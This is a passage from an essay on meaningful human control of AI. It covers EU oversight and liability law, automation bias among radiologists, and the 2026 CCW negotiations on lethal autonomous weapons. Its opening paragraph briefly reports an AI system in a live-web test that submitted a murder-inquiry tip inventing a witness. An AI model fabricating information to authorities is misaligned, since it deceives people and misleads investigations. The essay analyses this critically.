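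The system failed the tracking condition because it responded neither to a murder inquiry's need for true information nor to the fact that it had seen nothing. The case also supports Veluwenkamp's distinction, since a system could submit the form by following only the literal instructions, but would not have invented a witness if it had responded to normative reasons.

Tracing is harder to assess. Anthropic chose to run the test on live websites, so responsibility can rest on that choice, as a drunk driver's rests on the decision to drink, and the case therefore does not look like a responsibility gap. But tracing requires an individual who understood the risks beforehand, and a company's willingness to answer afterwards does not establish that there was one. Having someone to hold responsible also did not mean that anyone was in control when it mattered, since more than eleven weeks passed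 before the police heard about the tip.

### What European law provides

The EU's AI Act deals with control and leaves most questions of compensation to other laws. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These rules come close to the third property that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe, but they do not yet apply. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties to December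 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The revised Product Liability Directive meets part of the EGE's request for clarity about liability. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. Injured people can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that anyone was careless, so they may be compensated even where no individual deserves blame. They still have to prove the defect and its connection to the damage, but a court can presume either one if it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

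The Directive still leaves some victims without a claim. Manufacturers can generally escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which resembles the engineers' excuse in a responsibility gap. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury or damage to property, so a police force that wasted a week on a false tip would have no claim. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law therefore still governs most of these claims.

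### Do human overseers catch mistakes?

Article 14 is based on the assumption that a capable person with the power to override a system will often notice when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, who each graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale for the suspicion of cancer. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested grade that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

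Inexperienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. These figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, not readings with and without AI, so the radiologists might have made some of the mistakes without the software. The software was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. But the radiologists had the images in front of them, relevant training and full authority to disagree, and even the most experienced missed more than half of the errors. An employer or hospital that gave its overseers everything on Article 14's list would still have to measure whether they catch the system's mistakes.

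## What did the statement say about lethal autonomous weapons, and what followed?

The EGE named lethal autonomous weapons and self-driving cars as the two areas where "autonomous" systems had already caused prominent ethical debates, but it discussed the weapons in only a few short passages. It said their software is "not very different" from software in civilian use. For example, the image recognition that helps a car avoid pedestrians could also help an armed drone find its targets. A rule against dangerous weapons therefore has to address what people build with the software and how they use it, rather than simply prohibit a kind of software.

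The EGE reported that several non-governmental organisations were campaigning for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but it did not call for one itself. It asked only what control over these weapons should mean and how to bring about "morally desirable forms" of it. This is more cautious than its argument from dignity might suggest. That argument opposes managing people like objects, and a weapon that selects people to kill from sensor data seems a clear case, but the EGE did not apply the argument to weapons. It relied instead on the requirement of moral responsibility, which can be met if humans control the weapon well enough.

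### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The EGE credited the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36, an organisation named after the provision of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. Article 36 used the phrase in an April 2013 paper on British policy. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and the organisation wanted it to explain how much control it meant. Article 36 developed the idea in a 2014 paper for the CCW and in *Killing by Machine* (2015).

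Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the 2015 paper for the principle that humans, "not computers and their algorithms", should remain in control of decisions about lethal military operations. The EGE used almost the same words but left out the reference to military operations, so its principle covered "autonomous" systems in general.

Diplomats liked the phrase "meaningful human control" partly because it seemed more precise than keeping a human "in the loop" and more active than "judgment". But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warned that policy-makers had no detailed theory of what it meant. The "broad consensus" the EGE saw was therefore mostly agreement on a phrase, which governments could all support even while they disagreed about how much control a soldier needs.

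### A misattributed quotation

The EGE also made the stronger claim that a majority of the parties to the CCW had endorsed the principle that autonomous weapons "that require no meaningful human control should be prohibited", citing "General Assembly UN, 2016".

Two independent experts, special rapporteurs Maina Kiai and Christof Heyns, wrote the quoted words in a 2016 report to the UN Human Rights Council on how states should manage demonstrations. The words do not come from the CCW or from any group of states. The sentence is one of the report's ten recommendations on the use of force at assemblies, and the one before it rules out automatic firearms for policing crowds. The reference to the General Assembly may come from the report's document number, which begins with "A" for the Assembly because the Council reports to it.

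The setting matters because police have far less freedom to kill than soldiers. Kiai and Heyns explain that officers may intentionally use lethal force only when strictly unavoidable to protect another life. In war, soldiers may lawfully attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat. A government could therefore accept the recommendation for its police and reject it for its army. But the sentence is not limited to the police, and campaigners read it broadly. Stop Killer Robots' *UN rapporteurs call for ban* presented it as a call to ban fully autonomous weapons, going further than UN reports of 2013 and 2014 that had asked only for a moratorium.

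The claim about a majority is no better supported. The CCW had about 125 parties, so a majority would have been at least 63. In a paper published shortly before the statement, Santoni de Sio and the EGE's own rapporteur, van den Hoven, quoted a Human Rights Watch count of nine states that had called for a pre-emptive ban by November 2015. Campaigners counted 22 by the end of 2017.

More states supported human control than supported a ban. In the same passage, Human Rights Watch reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) found "broad agreement among States" on keeping human control over a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets. The EGE had no good evidence that a majority wanted a ban, but it could have cited the ICRC's finding on human control.

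### What control requires of a soldier

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their theory of tracking and tracing with weapons in mind. They argue that a person's participation in an attack is not enough to put the weapon under control. Someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on causes the strike, but may lack both the information and the options to influence it in the ways that matter.

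To satisfy the tracking condition, a weapon would have to detect, for example, whether children are present at a target, and change its behaviour accordingly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought the robots of the time would fail this test on most battlefields because they could not tell civilians from fighters reliably or judge whether harm to civilians was out of proportion to the military gain. Better recognition software would help more with the first problem than with the second.

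Tracing requires someone who understands the system and knows that they may have to answer for it, which is a demanding standard for a commander. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, borrowing from Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, list what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon: its accuracy and explosive power, whether it could obey the laws of war in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators were trained. If the general cannot judge all this and nobody else in the chain meets the condition, the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

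The theory does not rule out highly autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think such a weapon could remain under control if the technology, training and institutions improved and commanders used it only for suitable operations. A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship on the open sea is a plausible candidate, because few civilians are likely to be nearby and the crew can learn its limits in advance.

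Human control also does not make an attack right. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers could use it anyway to gain an advantage, and on this theory the weapon would still be under meaningful human control. To prevent this, a treaty would have to prohibit certain weapons or certain uses of them as well as require control.

### Must a human decide each attack?

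Critics such as the legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell and the philosopher Peter Asaro want a stricter rule, under which a human must take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. Kiai and Heyns also asked that police "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". Such a rule is easier to check than tracking and tracing, since investigators can ask who approved a strike and when. But it could exclude the warship's gun, which may have only seconds to fire, and a hurried soldier could satisfy it by approving any suggestion on the screen. Similarly, the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms had looked at every image themselves.

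The military lawyer Mark Roorda takes the opposite view. He argues that NATO's existing targeting procedures can keep a weapon under control even if nobody is involved when it fires, because commanders decide beforehand where and how to use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven object that commanders can follow a procedure without understanding the weapon.

The Holy See and others hold that delegating the decision to kill is wrong in itself, however advanced the machine. One reply is that the commander makes that decision and the machine only carries it out, as a guided missile does. This works well if the commander has chosen a particular tank, but it is less convincing if the commander has approved a category, such as armed men in a certain valley, and the weapon selects whom in that category to kill. Nobody has then considered the person it kills. Tracking and tracing do not require anyone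 to have done so, as long as the system responds to the right reasons. The EGE's words about dignity suggest that somebody should, but its demand for control does not settle whether anyone must.

The United States prefers to speak of human judgment rather than control. A Pentagon directive, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a paper for the CCW in August 2018, the American delegation argued that a weapon should carry out its commander's intentions, and that more manual control does not always help with this. This is close to the version of tracking that Veluwenkamp rejects, in which a system follows people's motives. The American wording usefully covers very different weapons, but it largely leaves the military to decide what is appropriate. "Meaningful" is hardly more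 precise, but it implies that control must be more than a formality.

### The European Union's line

The European Parliament went further than the EGE. On 12 September 2018 it voted by 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, for a resolution urging EU governments to work towards a binding international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The EGE probably had little influence on this, since the Parliament had already called for a ban in a 2014 resolution on armed drones. The 2018 resolution defined the weapons as ones "without meaningful human control" over selecting and attacking individual targets, so banning them would be nearly the same as requiring human control. The resolution also excluded systems designed to defend forces and populations against fast threats such as missiles.

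The resolution was not binding, but part of the idea became law in the EU's funding rules. Article 10(6) of Regulation 2021/697, which established the European Defence Fund in 2021, bars the fund from paying to develop lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage targets in strikes against humans. The ban does not apply if such control is possible, even if soldiers seldom use it, and it does not cover strikes on vehicles or buildings. It also leaves governments free to develop such weapons with their own money.

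The AI Act does not regulate autonomous weapons, because Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the preamble, international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. If the software in weapons differs little from that in civilian products, the same image-recognition program could need effective human oversight when a company uses it for a high-risk civilian purpose but fall outside the Act when an army uses it to find targets.

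### The talks in Geneva

International law on the subject therefore depends heavily on the CCW. In 2019 its parties adopted guiding principles, one of which holds that humans must retain responsibility because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The EGE had taken much the same position, but the idea was common in Geneva, so the similarity does not show that the EGE influenced the principles. The principles did not use the phrase "meaningful human control".

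In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts (GGE) to formulate elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's drafts replaced "meaningful" with other wording. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a November 2024 version that would have prohibited using these weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) also used "context-appropriate" but put judgement before control. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event in September 2026 on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

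The July 2026 draft was more specific about human control than the word "meaningful" had been. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) explains that paragraph 36 required human judgement and control and set out four practical measures. Under these, only a human could change a weapon's targets or mission, and people had to be able to deactivate it. Paragraph 32 prohibited using a weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the laws of war require. A requirement of control alone would not cover a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon, but this prohibition would. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the structure but asked that "human" clearly qualify both "judgment" and "control".

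The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair understood the new description of these weapons to depend on what a system "is capable of doing", regardless of what its designers intended. On this reading, a weapon falls outside the description if soldiers have chosen a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, but not if they choose only a category and the weapon selects targets from it. Unlike the European Parliament's definition, this description includes weapons that humans control well, so it leaves open which of the weapons it covers should be lawful.

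Delegations agreed on the text but not on its force. At the same session, Türkiye said it understood the references to control and judgment as setting no new legal standard and not requiring constant human control. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. In a separate United Nations transcript, another delegation argued that human control was necessary to determine who is legally responsible for a war crime. This is close to the EGE's reason for demanding human control.

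At a review conference in November, every state then had to decide what to do with the text. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States and Russia had opposed new binding rules since at least March, according to a Reuters report that ThePrint carried that month. Because the CCW works by consensus, a few opponents could block what a large majority wanted.

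The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) contains two very different accounts of that compromise. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of these weapons. Swissinfo reported that the parties had failed to agree to negotiate a binding ban, which the United States and others opposed, and that campaigners saw the result as the lowest common denominator. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument.

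According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the experts have two years to write the text, and its legal status remains undecided. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement. Supporters of a treaty could turn to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Stop Killer Robots reported that 163 states had backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in one of the Assembly's committees on 29 October, but voting for it did not commit them to a treaty.

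### The school in Minab

Even a strict treaty on lethal autonomous weapons might not cover some of the most troubling military uses of AI. During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials blame the school deaths on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

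Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings, so it is not publicly established whether the software proposed the school as a target, what the people who approved the strike saw, or how long they had to check it. The pace of the campaign does not settle this either, because many officers can work at once and may have prepared targets in advance.

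If the press reports are right, somebody approved the strike without information that would have given them a decisive reason to stop it. The attack would then fail the tracking condition even though a person made the decision. But under the description the experts adopted in September, a system that leaves the final decision to a person is not a lethal autonomous weapon. The proposed rules on human control would therefore not apply, and the case would fall under the existing laws of war.
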